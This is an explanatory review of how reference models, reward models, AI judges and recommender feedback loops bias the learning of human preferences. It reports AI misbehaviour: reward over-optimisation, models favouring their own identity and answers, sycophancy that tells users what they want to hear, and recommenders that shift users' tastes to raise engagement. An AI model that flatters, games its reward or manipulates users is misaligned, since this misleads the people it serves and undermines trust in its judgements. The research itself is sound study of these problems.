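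The failure of the pure matching method illustrates the main argument for a reference model, which is that it can already write fluently. Korbak and colleagues list studies of translation, summarisation, dialogue and other tasks in which maximising reward made the output less fluent and more repetitive. For example, a model trained only on a reward for inoffensive text would score highest by always writing whichever sentence the reward model rates least offensive.

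The penalty also limits the damage from errors in the reward model, which is an imperfect guide to what people want and is least reliable on texts unlike the ones they compared. Raheja and Pochhi explain that as training moves the policy further from the reference model, the measured reward keeps rising while the true reward rises at first and then falls. Near the reference model, the policy produces text more like what people compared, so the reward model scores it more reliably.

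It is less clear that the penalty does this better than other ways of limiting change. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that at the same KL distance from the reference model, training with an explicit penalty achieved higher measured reward than training without one, but no higher true reward. Stopping early may therefore protect against reward-model errors about as well as the penalty. Stopping early doesn't remove the bias, because it also works by keeping the policy closer to the reference model.

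The penalty also preserves what the reference model has learned about people's tastes, for example that most people want cheap flights. But it equally preserves habits, such as a tendency to recommend whichever option comes first in a list, because nothing in the formula separates knowledge from habit.

### Should an assistant match opinion shares?

Xiao and colleagues want preference matching only for questions that depend on opinion or taste. If 30% of raters choose a wrong answer to an arithmetic question, an assistant shouldn't give that answer 30% of the time. Even for matters of taste, whether matching is the right goal depends on what the answer is for.

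Suppose an assistant must recommend one flight to a traveller it knows nothing about. If it always recommends the nonstop flight, it satisfies 70% of travellers. If it instead matches the population by randomly recommending the nonstop flight 70% of the time, it satisfies only 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The assistant trained with β = 1, which recommends the cheap flight 79% of the time, satisfies about 38%. Following the majority is therefore best for a single recommendation, and a small β comes very close to that.

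Matching looks better when an assistant's answers stand in for a survey. Xiao and colleagues describe a restaurant chain that is choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish and needs to know whether its customers are split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80. A model that always named the more popular dish would not reveal the exact split. Matching does reveal it, but only to someone who asks the same question many times. A model that states the percentages in each answer would serve the chain better.

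In an example from Slocum and colleagues, 55% of people might say the best way to reduce income inequality is to increase the minimum wage, while the rest divide among three other policies. An assistant that gave the majority answer to millions of users could reinforce the dominant view. Randomly varying its answers to match these proportions would expose more people to minority views, but each user would still see only one policy. A response that set out all four would serve most users better.

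Variety helps when a user can try several answers. Slocum and colleagues found that, on the hardest school maths problems they tested, their more varied model was 10% better than the standard one at finding a correct solution within 128 attempts. The standard model did best on easy and medium problems.

In one widely used set of comparisons, raters disagreed with one another 37% of the time, and Slocum and colleagues note that much of this may be random error. To the extent that it is, favouring the majority corrects mistakes, as a vote does, while matching reproduces them. But if the disagreement reflects lasting differences in taste, the same people get the wrong recommendation every time. Neither favouring the majority nor matching can fix this, because both ignore who is asking.

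### The reward inside direct preference optimisation

Many developers train on comparisons without building a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, rearranges the solution of the RLHF objective to express the reward in terms of the policy:

reward(y) = β × log(π(y) / reference(y)) + β × log Z

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels out of any comparison between two of them. DPO trains the model until the remaining term, called the implicit reward, predicts people's choices. A response has a high implicit reward if the trained model gives it much more probability than the reference model does.

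In the flight example with β = 1, training raises the probability of recommending the nonstop flight from 10% to 21% and lowers that of the cheap one from 90% to 79%. The implicit rewards are log(21/10) and log(79/90), and they differ by about 0.85, as a 70/30 preference implies. The trained model therefore contains a correct estimate of what people prefer, but it still recommends the cheap flight most of the time. In projection, by contrast, the estimate would be wrong. Anyone who treated the model's recommendations as its estimate of what travellers want would still be misled in the same way.

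Real models may stay closer to their starting point than the formula predicts. Chen and colleagues measured how often trained models gave the response people preferred a higher probability than the rejected one. Most models did so less than 60% of the time on common data sets. On one set, four models scored 53% or 54% after an adjustment for length. Perfect training would typically have reached between 73% and 98%, depending on the model. DPO rarely corrected a ranking that the reference model had wrong, and the paper proves that even mild errors in the reference model can make this very hard. So actual training may fall well short of the formula's prediction that, at β = 0.1, a 70% majority easily overturns a 90/10 habit.

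Raheja and Pochhi point out that the implicit reward also becomes unreliable for responses to which the reference model assigns a very low probability, because the formula divides by that probability. Some newer methods drop the reference model from the formula. SimPO, for example, scores a response by its average log-probability per token under the model being trained. That model still starts from weights that earlier training produced, so its earlier tendencies can influence the result even without a penalty.

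### Several reference models

Using several reference models can also reduce dependence on one model's habits. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) gives the exact solution when each reference model has its own penalty and the penalties' weights add up to one. The solution replaces the single reference probability with a rescaled product of the reference models' probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight.

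Suppose a second reference model gives the nonstop recommendation 90%, the reverse of the first. If the two models have equal weight, their biases cancel, and at β = 1 the trained assistant recommends the nonstop flight 70% of the time, which is what people would want if the goal were to match their preferences. If the second model instead gives it 20%, the trained assistant recommends it 28% of the time, which is better than the 21% with one reference model but still reverses the majority preference. Adding reference models therefore helps most when their biases differ, but the comparison of 21 language models described earlier found that their responses expressed much the same values. Because the formula multiplies probabilities, a response that one reference model gives a very low probability stays unlikely unless its reward is very high.

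### Training without the penalty

Recent training relies on the KL penalty less than early RLHF did. Lambert's *Lecture 10*, part of a 2026 course on training language models, explains that the first RLHF work on language models adjusted β automatically. Developers set a target distance from the reference model, and β rose when the policy moved too far and fell when it moved too little. β therefore depended on how far the policy had moved, but not on how much people had revealed about their preferences. Later developers mostly chose a small fixed β, and many of those who train models to reason have removed the penalty.

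One reason is that much of this training no longer uses a reward model. Instead, a program checks whether a mathematical answer is correct or whether code passes its tests, and a policy has fewer ways to exploit such a check than a model of human taste. According to Lambert, the developers of GLM-5 dropped the penalty to speed up improvement, and the published recipes for the Kimi models from K2 to K3 include neither a penalty nor a reference model. For TMax, a recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert and colleagues found that a small penalty made collapse less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β to zero.

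A model may take more than twenty turns to finish a long task that involves using tools, and its weights may change before it finishes. Newer methods therefore limit how far the policy can move from the version that generated the training data, which is usually only slightly older. Because this reference version changes along with the policy, the limit can slow the loss of an old habit but doesn't prevent it.

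Lambert cites evidence that even without a KL penalty, reinforcement learning on a model's own responses tends to find solutions close to the starting model. A model trained this way can only learn from responses it produces, so if it almost never recommends a nonstop flight, training has few chances to reward it for doing so.

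## Inherited values in reward models and AI judges

Real reward models have biases of their own. The KL penalty calculation left these out because it assumed that the reward correctly summarized what people prefer, so all the bias came from the reference model. Developers usually build a reward model by starting with a trained language model, replacing the part that outputs word probabilities with one that outputs a single score, and training the result on people's comparisons of answers. The language model's original weights affect which answers the reward model treats as similar, and therefore how it scores answers that nobody compared. In this way, they act as an implicit prior over human preferences.

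### Love and freedom

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, looked for this prior in ten leading open reward models, some built on Llama, Meta's family of language models, and the rest on Google's Gemma. The researchers gave each reward model a question and had it score every token in its vocabulary as a possible answer. In earlier work with this method, they had asked, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A Gemma-based model scored versions of "Love" highest, while a Llama-based model from the same developer, trained on the same comparisons, scored versions of "Freedom" highest.

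The new study used 54 versions of the question, half about the greatest thing and half about the worst, and a list of 263 words that psychologists had sorted into two groups. Agency words, such as "success" and "skills", concern individual goals, and communion words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships. On the positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on the negative questions. The averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43).

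Both families gave high scores to communion words. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, compared with 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for the Llama-based ones. On a second list, of 2,040 words about morality, the Llama-based models ranked authority and fairness higher on the positive questions, while the Gemma-based ones ranked care, loyalty and sanctity higher. On the negative questions, the pattern clearly reversed only for care.

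Christian and colleagues then traced the difference to the underlying language models. Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B showed the same pattern in the probabilities they gave to 82 nouns, even in their pretrained-only versions. The researchers also used a form of the log-ratio reward from direct preference optimisation to find the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. Out of about 85,500 tokens, "Freedom" scored highest and "Love" second lowest, just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, and the gap generally grew with model size.

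Nobody asked people the 54 questions, so the study can't show which family is closer to human opinion. But when two reward models trained on the same comparisons give different estimates of what people prefer, at least one must be wrong. The difference comes from their pretraining, and people's comparisons don't support it. This is projection, although the reward model attributes to people a leaning in its starting weights rather than a goal it pursues.

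### How many comparisons remove the leaning

To see whether human feedback removes the difference, the researchers trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with identical data and settings. In a run with about 77,000 comparisons, the difference was largest at the start and shrank over the first few thousand steps. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice", and the Llama-based model raised its scores for communion words such as "families". The rankings stabilised about a third of the way through training, but some difference remained.

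Other runs used between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from a different collection. The source of the data made little difference. The gap shrank with more data, but it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to mitigate it. In this respect, the starting model behaves like an ordinary prior, which loses weight as evidence accumulates.

In two other results, differences between model families persisted after many comparisons. Reward models built on Qwen, a Chinese model family, favoured communion even more than Gemma-based ones, and after 100,000 comparisons they still differed from both other families. Another team's Llama- and Gemma-based reward models showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 comparisons. That team used a regularisation method that preserves the model's ability to write text, and Christian and colleagues suspect it preserves the model's leanings too. They did not test this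 separately. If they are right, the regularisation works like a fixed anchor weight, which more data can't reduce.

The figure of 100,000 comes from tests of small models, using one pair of values and one-word answers. Few comparisons in an ordinary data set concern the greatest thing ever, so the prior may have unusual influence on such questions. However, the earlier work found similar patterns in longer answers. A large AI company can collect 100,000 comparisons, but a hospital that wants a reward model of its own patients' preferences probably can't.

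An inherited leaning also limits what developers gain by weakening the KL penalty. Suppose 70% of travellers prefer the nonstop flight, a reward gap of 0.85 in its favour, but the reward model's starting weights lower that flight's score by 1, making the gap −0.15. With an evenly split reference model and a KL weight β of 0.1, the trained assistant recommends the nonstop flight 18% of the time. With a correct reward, it would recommend that flight almost always. A smaller β would lower the 18% further, because it also amplifies the reward's errors. Christian and colleagues therefore argue that correcting the bias from KL regularisation solves only half the problem.

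Reward models also make errors that need not come from the starting model. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested models that predict human preferences on pairs of answers built to isolate features such as wordiness. The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. This rate overstates how often they err on ordinary answers, because the researchers designed the pairs to expose such errors. The features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the trained models' preferences and −0.12 with people's. If a reward model learned to favour long answers because the better answers in its training data happened to be long, its error comes from a misleading pattern in that data rather than from projection. The paper's remedy is to add training examples in which the answer with the misleading feature loses.

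### Guessing how many people agree

Developers can also skip the reward model and prompt a language model to judge answers or simulate a user. The model then relies on its own dispositions and on whatever the prompt says about the people concerned.

Choi and colleagues' experiment on false consensus comes closest to a direct test of projection in this setting. Each model answered as 40 invented students who differed in name, gender and nationality. In each role, it was assigned a choice and then estimated how many people would agree with it.

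The models usually, but not always, showed a smaller effect than people. In a story about signing a release for a supermarket commercial, the difference between the estimates under the two assigned choices was 40.5 percentage points for Mixtral, 25.5 for Claude 3 and 1.0 for LLaMA 2, compared with 18.3 for the original human participants. The effect also appeared when the models chose freely and their answers were divided. This is still weak evidence that a model projects its own leanings, because the researchers had turned off random sampling, so any division in a model's answers probably came from the characters it was playing.

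Changing the prompt could remove the effect or reverse it. Adding an argument against the assigned choice moved Claude 3's difference in the supermarket story from 25.5 points to −29.5. An irrelevant passage of similar length raised LLaMA 2's from 1.0 to 37.0. Asking for reasoning first often reduced the difference. GPT-4's fell from 20 points to 0.3 in a story about voting on space research, and Claude 3's fell to 2.3 in the supermarket story when it was asked to reconsider its reasoning. But the same request raised GPT-4's difference in the supermarket story from 8.3 to 24.5. Because the estimates change this much with the wording, they don't seem to reflect a stable belief about other people.

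### Simulated users

Companies and researchers increasingly use language models to simulate customers or survey respondents. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a simulated user can have no preference about something. The researchers described a user who either liked or disliked risk, then had the model choose between a vivid tangerine phone case and a muted pewter one. Although the description didn't mention colour, the user's attitude to risk affected which case the model chose. This is a reasonable guess if people who like risk tend to like bright colours.

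When the researchers then added to the description that the user strongly preferred one kind of colour, the unwanted influence nearly vanished. Across 477 test cases and five open models, at most 3.6% of cases shifted by more than 15 percentage points when the attitude to risk changed. When they instead added that the user had no colour preference, between 37.7% and 76.3% of cases still shifted by that much, depending on the model. A user with no preference doesn't have to pick each colour half the time, but her attitude to risk shouldn't change how often she picks orange.

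The models had usually processed the instruction. When asked what the description said about colour, they often answered correctly, but risk still influenced their choices. When the researchers blocked the models from using the risk description while comparing options, the unwanted shifts fell by 72% to 88%. Blocking the description completely also removed nearly all of its influence on choices where risk should matter. The researchers conclude that a stated preference works by outweighing the persona's influence, while a statement of neutrality adds nothing that could outweigh it.

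Such shifts can distort a study's results. In one experiment, simulated investors chose between a volatile fund and a stable one, and the prompt said that the brochure colours were random. Changing the investor from cautious to risk-loving raised the probability of choosing the volatile fund by 95 percentage points when that fund had the vivid brochure, but by only 69.5 when the stable fund had it.

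Ren and colleagues found that the unwanted influence comes from the description of the user, through associations that the models apparently learned in pretraining. They did not find models attributing their own wants to users, but their results do show that developers can't get a neutral prior from a language model just by asking for one. A travel assistant told that a thrifty customer doesn't care where she sits may still give her a different seat from the one it gives a big spender who doesn't care either.

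*Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026) compares preferences simulated by AI models with the choices of real people. The researchers used 29 tests in which organisations had asked a total of 2,073 people to pick between designs for things like apps and websites, and had GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 simulate the participants. Across 78 tasks, GPT-4.1 found the most popular design 53% of the time and GPT-5.2 65%, though the researchers judged that the newer model brought no significant improvement overall. Adding details about the participants' age, education and personality made hardly any difference.

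The kind of error depended on how the researchers set up the simulation. When GPT-4.1 answered for a whole group at once, it spread its choices too evenly, making people look less decisive than they were. When it played one participant at a time, it gave nearly everyone the same answer, and the results differed significantly from the real ones in 91% of tasks. Those uniform answers might reflect the model's own preferences, which would be projection, but the study didn't measure those preferences, so it shows only that the simulations were inaccurate. Two of the three researchers work for both a university and UXtweak, the platform that supplied the tests and whose business includes research with real participants, so an independent replication would be valuable.

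### Does the assistant's taste lie beneath every persona?

A model with one underlying set of preferences might attribute them to every user it simulated. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues report evidence against this possibility in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026). They had Gemma-3-27B choose between pairs of tasks, such as solving a maths problem or writing a story, and estimated from its choices how much it favoured each of 6,000 tasks. They then trained a probe, a simple formula that predicts these preferences from the model's internal activity.

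The researchers repeated this while the model played six personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and a sadist. A probe trained on one persona partly predicted the preferences of the others. The probe trained on the default assistant partly predicted even the sadist's preferences, which ran slightly opposite to the assistant's. The model therefore represents the personas' preferences in partly the same way.

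The probes' mistakes are more relevant to projection. A probe trained on one persona, such as the slacker, and applied to another, such as the sadist, mostly erred towards the persona it was trained on. If the assistant's preferences lay beneath every persona, it should have erred towards the assistant. After the researchers controlled for the target persona's true preferences, the probes' predictions had an average correlation of 0.67 with the training persona's preferences and 0.29 with the assistant's. When they also controlled for the training persona's preferences, the remaining errors most resembled the mathematician's preferences. The assistant came second, about level with two other personas, so it was "not a special attractor".

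This weakens the idea that a chatbot's default character is a universal anchor, but the evidence is indirect because the experiment concerns which tasks a persona would choose, whereas projection concerns what a model infers that somebody else wants. Most of the evidence also comes from prompted personas in a single model. In a larger Qwen model with a sadistic persona trained into its weights, probes barely transferred between that persona and the default assistant in either direction.

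### Favouring oneself

Self-preference requires no belief about anyone else, though it can look like projection. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* describes 72 experiments with eight models. In the basic test, a model assigned one of two names to each word in a list of pleasant and unpleasant words. On its public website, GPT-4o's answers favoured its own name 98% of the time against Gemini and 90% against Claude. The preference disappeared in tests through the developer API.

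The researchers suspected that the interface version showed no preference because it lacked the hidden instruction that identifies the model, which begins "You are ChatGPT". When they added a similar instruction, the preference returned. When they told GPT-4o that it was Gemini, it favoured Gemini almost every time, so the preference can't have come from a fixed bias towards its own products.

The effect also appeared in practical judgements. GPT-4o rated a job candidate who praised ChatGPT and dismissed Gemini at 5.17 out of 7, and one who did the reverse at 4.98. When told it was Gemini, it rated the second candidate higher, at 5.12 to 5.05. Across hiring, security software and medical chatbots, GPT-4o and Gemini favoured the option linked to their supposed identity about 66% of the time. Telling them to be neutral and unbiased lowered the rate by less than a percentage point in the experiments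 where this was tested.

A judge's favouritism towards its own answers is harder to interpret, because those answers may be better. A judge that can't solve a hard problem may also fail to spot the mistake in its own solution. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes comparing how strongly a judge favours its own wrong answer with how strongly it favours an equally wrong answer from a model of similar ability, and counting only the excess as self-preference. *UDA* (2025) reports that, compared with other judges, some models overrated their own answers by up to 90% and others underrated them by up to 38%.

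Familiarity may explain part of this favouritism. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that judges gave higher ratings than people did to text to which they assigned high probability, whether or not they had written it. A model usually assigns high probability to its own answers. If a judge's task is to predict which answer people would like, scoring familiar text too highly is a form of projection, because the judge treats what it would be likely to write as what people want to read.

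### Sycophancy

While a projecting assistant gives too much weight to its own leanings, a sycophantic one, which tends to flatter or agree with users, gives too much weight to what the user appears to want to hear. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, attribute much of this behaviour to a mistaken assumption about users. They asked models to describe what the writers of various messages wanted. For questions about personal conflicts and advice, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the replies.

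They then identified directions in two Llama models' internal activity that corresponded to such assumptions. Weakening the assumption that the user wanted validation or emotional support made the models flatter users less, with little loss of quality. However, strengthening the assumption that the user wanted objectivity made them hedge more. The method had little effect on factual errors, perhaps because changing what a model assumes about the user doesn't give it knowledge it lacks.

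Cheng and colleagues suggest that the assumption comes from conversations between people, where someone who asks "Was I wrong?" often wants comfort. For a set of such questions from an internet forum, 68% of responses said that someone asking another person would mainly want reassurance or emotional support, compared with 54% for someone asking an AI. Part of the gap may come from wording, since one group was asked what the asker wanted and the other what they themselves would expect. If the explanation is right, the sycophantic model is using something like a population prior, but one drawn from conversations between people rather than conversations with an AI.

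### When AI judgements replace human labels

Many developers now use language models to produce some or all of the comparisons that train other models, because AI judgements are faster and cheaper to collect than human ones. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) notes that the usual training methods ultimately depend on either human labels or models that simulate them. Replacing human judgements matters most for an inherited leaning, because independent evidence from people is what reduces it.

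Suppose 70% of travellers prefer the nonstop flight, but an AI judge picks it in only 40% of comparisons. A reward model trained on the judge's labels will predict that most travellers prefer the layover. Training on a million of these labels would make the model more confident but no more accurate. Adding 10,000 human labels to that million would raise the nonstop flight's share of the labels to only 40.3%. People would have to supply more than a third of all the labels before the model predicted that most travellers prefer the nonstop flight.

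If the judge, the reward model and the reference model all come from the same language model, that model's leanings enter the process three times. A judge from another model family would help if it had different leanings. But *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour models from their own family and even unrelated models that behave similarly, so a panel of judges may be less independent than it looks.

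How much an AI judge's own preferences distort its picture of human preferences depends on what it is judging. *AI-AI Bias* (2024) reports that language models favour text written by language models. It also describes a test in which a small group of research assistants chose between human and AI writing without knowing which was which. They picked the AI's product descriptions less than 30% of the time, but chose GPT-4's abstracts of scientific papers about 60% of the time. A judge that favoured AI writing would therefore have misrepresented these readers' taste in product descriptions while roughly matching their taste in abstracts.

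A small set of human labels is more useful for checking an AI judge than for mixing with the judge's labels to reduce the overall error. If people and the judge rate the same 10,000 pairs of flights, developers might find that the judge understates the appeal of nonstop flights by 30 percentage points, and they can then correct its other labels. The correction applies only to choices like those in the sample, so a judge checked on flights may still be wrong about what people want from a hotel.

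## Recommender systems: learning tastes from the system's own past choices

Recommender systems usually have plenty of human data. A video service may record thousands of clicks from one user, far more judgements than a company training a reward model could ask her for. But she can click only on what the service shows her, and the service chooses those videos based on its existing estimate of her tastes. In this feedback loop, the clicks used to update the estimate partly reflect the estimate itself, and collecting more clicks doesn't reduce its influence.

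### How the loop works

Suppose a user likes comedies and documentaries equally and clicks on half of the videos she sees of each kind. The service starts by assuming that she prefers comedies, perhaps because most users do, and gives them 90 of 100 slots. She clicks on 45 comedies and 5 documentaries. If the service infers her tastes from these shares, it will estimate a 90% preference for comedies, the same share of slots it gave them because of its initial assumption. After 10,000 slots, the clicks would be 4,500 to 500, and the estimate would be just as wrong but look much more certain.

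In general,

click odds = slot odds × (click rate for comedies / click rate for documentaries)

This has the same form as the RLHF solution, in which the reference model's odds multiply people's preferences. Here the slot odds are 9 to 1 and the click rates are equal, so the click odds are also 9 to 1. If the service keeps dividing each new set of 100 slots in proportion to her clicks, the split will stay at 9 to 1.

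Now suppose she prefers documentaries, clicking on 60% of those she sees and 40% of the comedies. If the service retrains only on the latest clicks, the ratio of comedies to documentaries it shows falls by a third each round, from 9 to 6 to 4, and documentaries get most of the slots only after six rounds. The ratio keeps falling, and after twenty rounds comedies get fewer than one slot in 300, although she still likes them. The loop first preserves a wrong belief and then exaggerates a modest preference. Both errors are worse if the service favours the leading category more strongly. If it allots slots in proportion to the squares of the clicks, a click ratio of 45 to 5 becomes a slot ratio of 81 to 1 in a single round.

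The service can recover her equal tastes by dividing clicks by impressions, the number of times it showed each kind of video. This gives 50% for both comedies (45/90) and documentaries (5/10). The estimate for documentaries is less reliable because it rests on only 10 impressions. Its typical error is 16 percentage points, compared with 5 for comedies. If the service never shows her a documentary, the calculation becomes 0/0, and the service has only its original assumption to go on.

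Ignoring impressions is a form of the choice set error described earlier, in which an assistant assumed that a traveller had seen all forty flights. *Towards Fair Personalization by Avoiding Feedback Loops* (Çapan, Bozal and colleagues, 2020) simulated this error with a user who saw only two of five options at a time. One model took account of which two options were shown, and the other treated every choice as if it were among all five. When the system included the third-best option in every pair, the model that ignored the pairs still overestimated that option after 10,000 choices, while the other model did not. In another test, the user made the first 100 choices between the two worst options. The model that took account of the pairs didn't count these choices against the options it had not yet shown, and it eventually learned to offer the best two.

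### Simulated users who grow alike

With many users, the loop may also make people's behaviour more alike. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated communities of 100 users with fixed tastes. Ten new items arrived in each round, and each user picked one item according to her tastes and its place in the recommended list. She would pick the tenth item over the first only if it appealed to her about six times as much. The researchers tested recommenders based on popularity, item features, friends' choices, and patterns in everyone's choices, and compared them with a random recommender and an ideal one based on each user's true tastes. They averaged the results over ten simulated worlds.

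The researchers paired each user with the user the recommender rated most similar, and measured how much the items they had consumed overlapped. They then subtracted the overlap that the ideal recommender produced, because similar people should overlap somewhat. When the recommenders trained only once, after 50 rounds, a slight excess appeared and then faded. When they first trained after 10 rounds and then retrained every round after that, all except the random one made users' behaviour more alike than their tastes justified, with no matching gain in utility (how much users got out of the items). The losses were unequal, and users who got less out of the platform generally overlapped more with the user they were paired with. This could happen if a crude model of tastes works worst for unusual users, although the correlation doesn't prove that the overlap caused their losses.

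It isn't certain that the loop caused the similarity. Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, compared a recommender that learned from reactions to its own recommendations with one that learned from reactions to randomly chosen items, which removes the loop. In their version of Chaney and colleagues' simulation, the recommender without the loop made users' recommendations more alike. In a second simulation, based on real film ratings, the loop did increase similarity. A recommender can therefore make people look alike just because its model of tastes is too simple or it has too little data. Retraining also wasn't the only difference between Chaney and colleagues' two set-ups, because the retrained systems began with 10 rounds of data instead of 50.

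The loop can also make popular items more popular. Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, started from about a million ratings that 6,040 people had given to 3,706 films. In each of 20 rounds, a recommender trained on the ratings and gave every user a list, and the program added a film from the list to the user's record with a simulated rating. If the recommended films are more popular than the films in the data by an average of θ, adding K new ratings to D old ones raises the average popularity in the data by

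θ × K / (D + K)

The next round starts from this higher level. Over the 20 rounds, the average popularity of the recommended films rose with all three algorithms in the study, and the lists covered fewer different films.

The effect was stronger for women, who made up 28% of the users and gave 25% of the ratings. The mix of genres in their records moved towards the original average for all users, which mostly reflected men's ratings, while the men's mix moved slightly away from it. Women's records also ended up further from their starting point than men's did. Mansoury and colleagues point out that the system's picture of users had changed, not the users' actual tastes. The simulation probably overstates the drift, because its users picked films purely by their position in the list. A woman who disliked action films would still have picked them if the system put them near the top.

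In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) let simulated users ignore the recommender some of the time. They used the records of 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 users of the music service Last.fm, and retrained the recommenders periodically. At the end of a simulation, users who followed recommendations more often could have more varied consumption than those who followed them less often. But when the researchers held that rate fixed, each user's consumption became less varied over time, whichever recommender they tested. Recommendations may not explain the whole decline, because even when the simulated users chose for themselves, 80% of the items they considered were either popular overall or ones they had often chosen before.

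### Evidence from a real platform

Experiments with real users give conflicting results. In some of those reviewed by Barlacchi and colleagues, recommendations broadened what individuals consumed while concentrating total demand on fewer items, and in others individuals' choices became narrower.

Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a platform's brief intervention in its own feedback loop. In 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms asked 28 celebrities to record messages telling viewers to go to sleep. For about a week, it ranked these videos higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users. Each user's boost ended once one of the messages had appeared in their feed, which typically contained about 400 videos a day. The researchers analysed 200,000 users, half with the boost and half without.

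The campaign backfired. While it ran, people in the boosted group spent 14.75% more time on the app in those night hours than the others did, and 2.18% more time overall. Eight weeks later, their night use was still 3.6% higher. Luo and colleagues suggest that the platform had underestimated some users' interest in celebrity videos and rarely showed them any, so they had few chances to reveal that interest. In their account, the sleep message gave them one, and the system learned from their response.

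Some of the evidence supports this explanation. After the campaign, the boosted group's feeds contained a larger share of other kinds of video that celebrity fans tend to watch. The share of celebrity videos rose most for users who had previously seen a moderate number of them, presumably the users about whom the system had most to learn. However, the differences between these groups of users were not statistically significant. Other results fit less well. Over the next eight weeks, the share of celebrity videos was only 0.6% higher in the boosted group's feeds than in the other group's, while the share of gaming videos was 3.9% higher. Because the ranking also depends on the time of day, part of the new mix might reflect more viewing at night. Luo and colleagues could not observe the system's estimates of users' tastes or fully rule out that the messages worked as advertising.

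The experiment is good evidence that a tiny change in what a platform shows can affect people's viewing for weeks, but weaker evidence that the change corrected a mistaken belief about their tastes. Even if it did, people may watch more than they want to, such as when someone watches videos at 3 a.m. but wishes they were asleep. The platform ranks videos by predicted viewing time, likes and shares, weighted to suit its business goals. Its objective therefore influences which videos people see, and so which of their tastes it can learn about.

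### Ratings that drift towards predictions

Asking people for their opinions doesn't fully solve the problem, because the system's prediction can influence the answer. Cosley, Lam and colleagues found in *Is seeing believing?* (2003) that people who saw a predicted rating tended to move their own rating towards it, whether or not the prediction was accurate, but that they could detect systems that manipulated the predictions. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013) reports a similar effect in three laboratory experiments. In two of them, people rated television programmes immediately after watching, and the displayed rating still pulled their ratings towards it.

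Suppose viewers would give a film 3 stars on their own, but the system predicts 4 and they give that prediction 30% of the weight in their ratings. They will report 3.3 stars. The prediction then appears wrong by 0.7 stars when it is really wrong by 1, so a company that checks its predictions against these ratings will overestimate their accuracy.

If the system then predicts 3.3 stars for similar viewers, they will report 3.09, and the error keeps shrinking because each rating partly reflects the viewer's own opinion. This makes rating anchoring less persistent than the loop that kept clicks at 45 to 5. But the error shrinks only if people keep rating the film. If the system's first prediction is too low, it may stop recommending the film before enough viewers have rated it to correct the prediction.

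Cosley and colleagues warn that opinions influenced by a system's predictions may be less useful for making recommendations to other people. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, looked for a way to display predictions that would bias people's ratings less. Graphical displays reduced the bias, but no design removed it. A service could hide its predictions until people had given their own ratings, but then the predictions couldn't help them decide what to watch.

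### When the tastes themselves change

Someone who watches comedies every night may come to like them more. A record of 45 comedies and 5 documentaries therefore has several possible explanations. The user may still like both equally and the service may have misjudged her, or its recommendations may have given her a real preference for comedies. Its estimate of her tastes may also be accurate, and it may show comedies because they keep her watching longer. Giving both kinds of video equal space would reveal whether she now prefers comedies, but not whether the service caused that preference or why it favoured comedies.

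In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users whose tastes drifted towards whatever they expected the system to show them. They designed the simulation so that users with certain tastes were more predictable, and so easier to keep engaged. One recommender maximised engagement at each step, while another used reinforcement learning to maximise it over the long term. The researchers then scored the content users had chosen against the users' tastes at the time, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations.

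| Recommender | Score by tastes at the time (engagement) | Score by initial tastes | Score by tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement by shifting users' tastes toward ones that were easier to satisfy, but its content was worthless judged by their original tastes. A system can shift tastes this way even if it estimates them accurately at every moment, so better preference inference would not prevent it.

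The recommender in the last row trained on all three scores with equal weight, which penalised it for moving users away from the other two sets of tastes. This resembles the KL penalty in RLHF, except that the anchor is the person's own tastes instead of the model's earlier behaviour. With the penalty, engagement was about 30% lower than the long-term recommender's. The penalty might also discourage changes that people would welcome, such as learning to enjoy opera. Carroll and colleagues include the tastes that would develop under random recommendations partly because a system that kept people's tastes fixed would also be undesirable.

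A real company couldn't look up these scores. It would have to predict from past records how each recommender would change people's tastes, and assume something about how tastes lead to clicks. When Carroll and colleagues tried this with a model trained on simulated records, it correctly ranked the long-term recommenders with and without the penalty, but estimated the unpenalised one's total score at 8.91 when the true figure was 6.33. They also designed the simulation so that shifting tastes would be rewarded, so it can't measure how often real recommenders do this.

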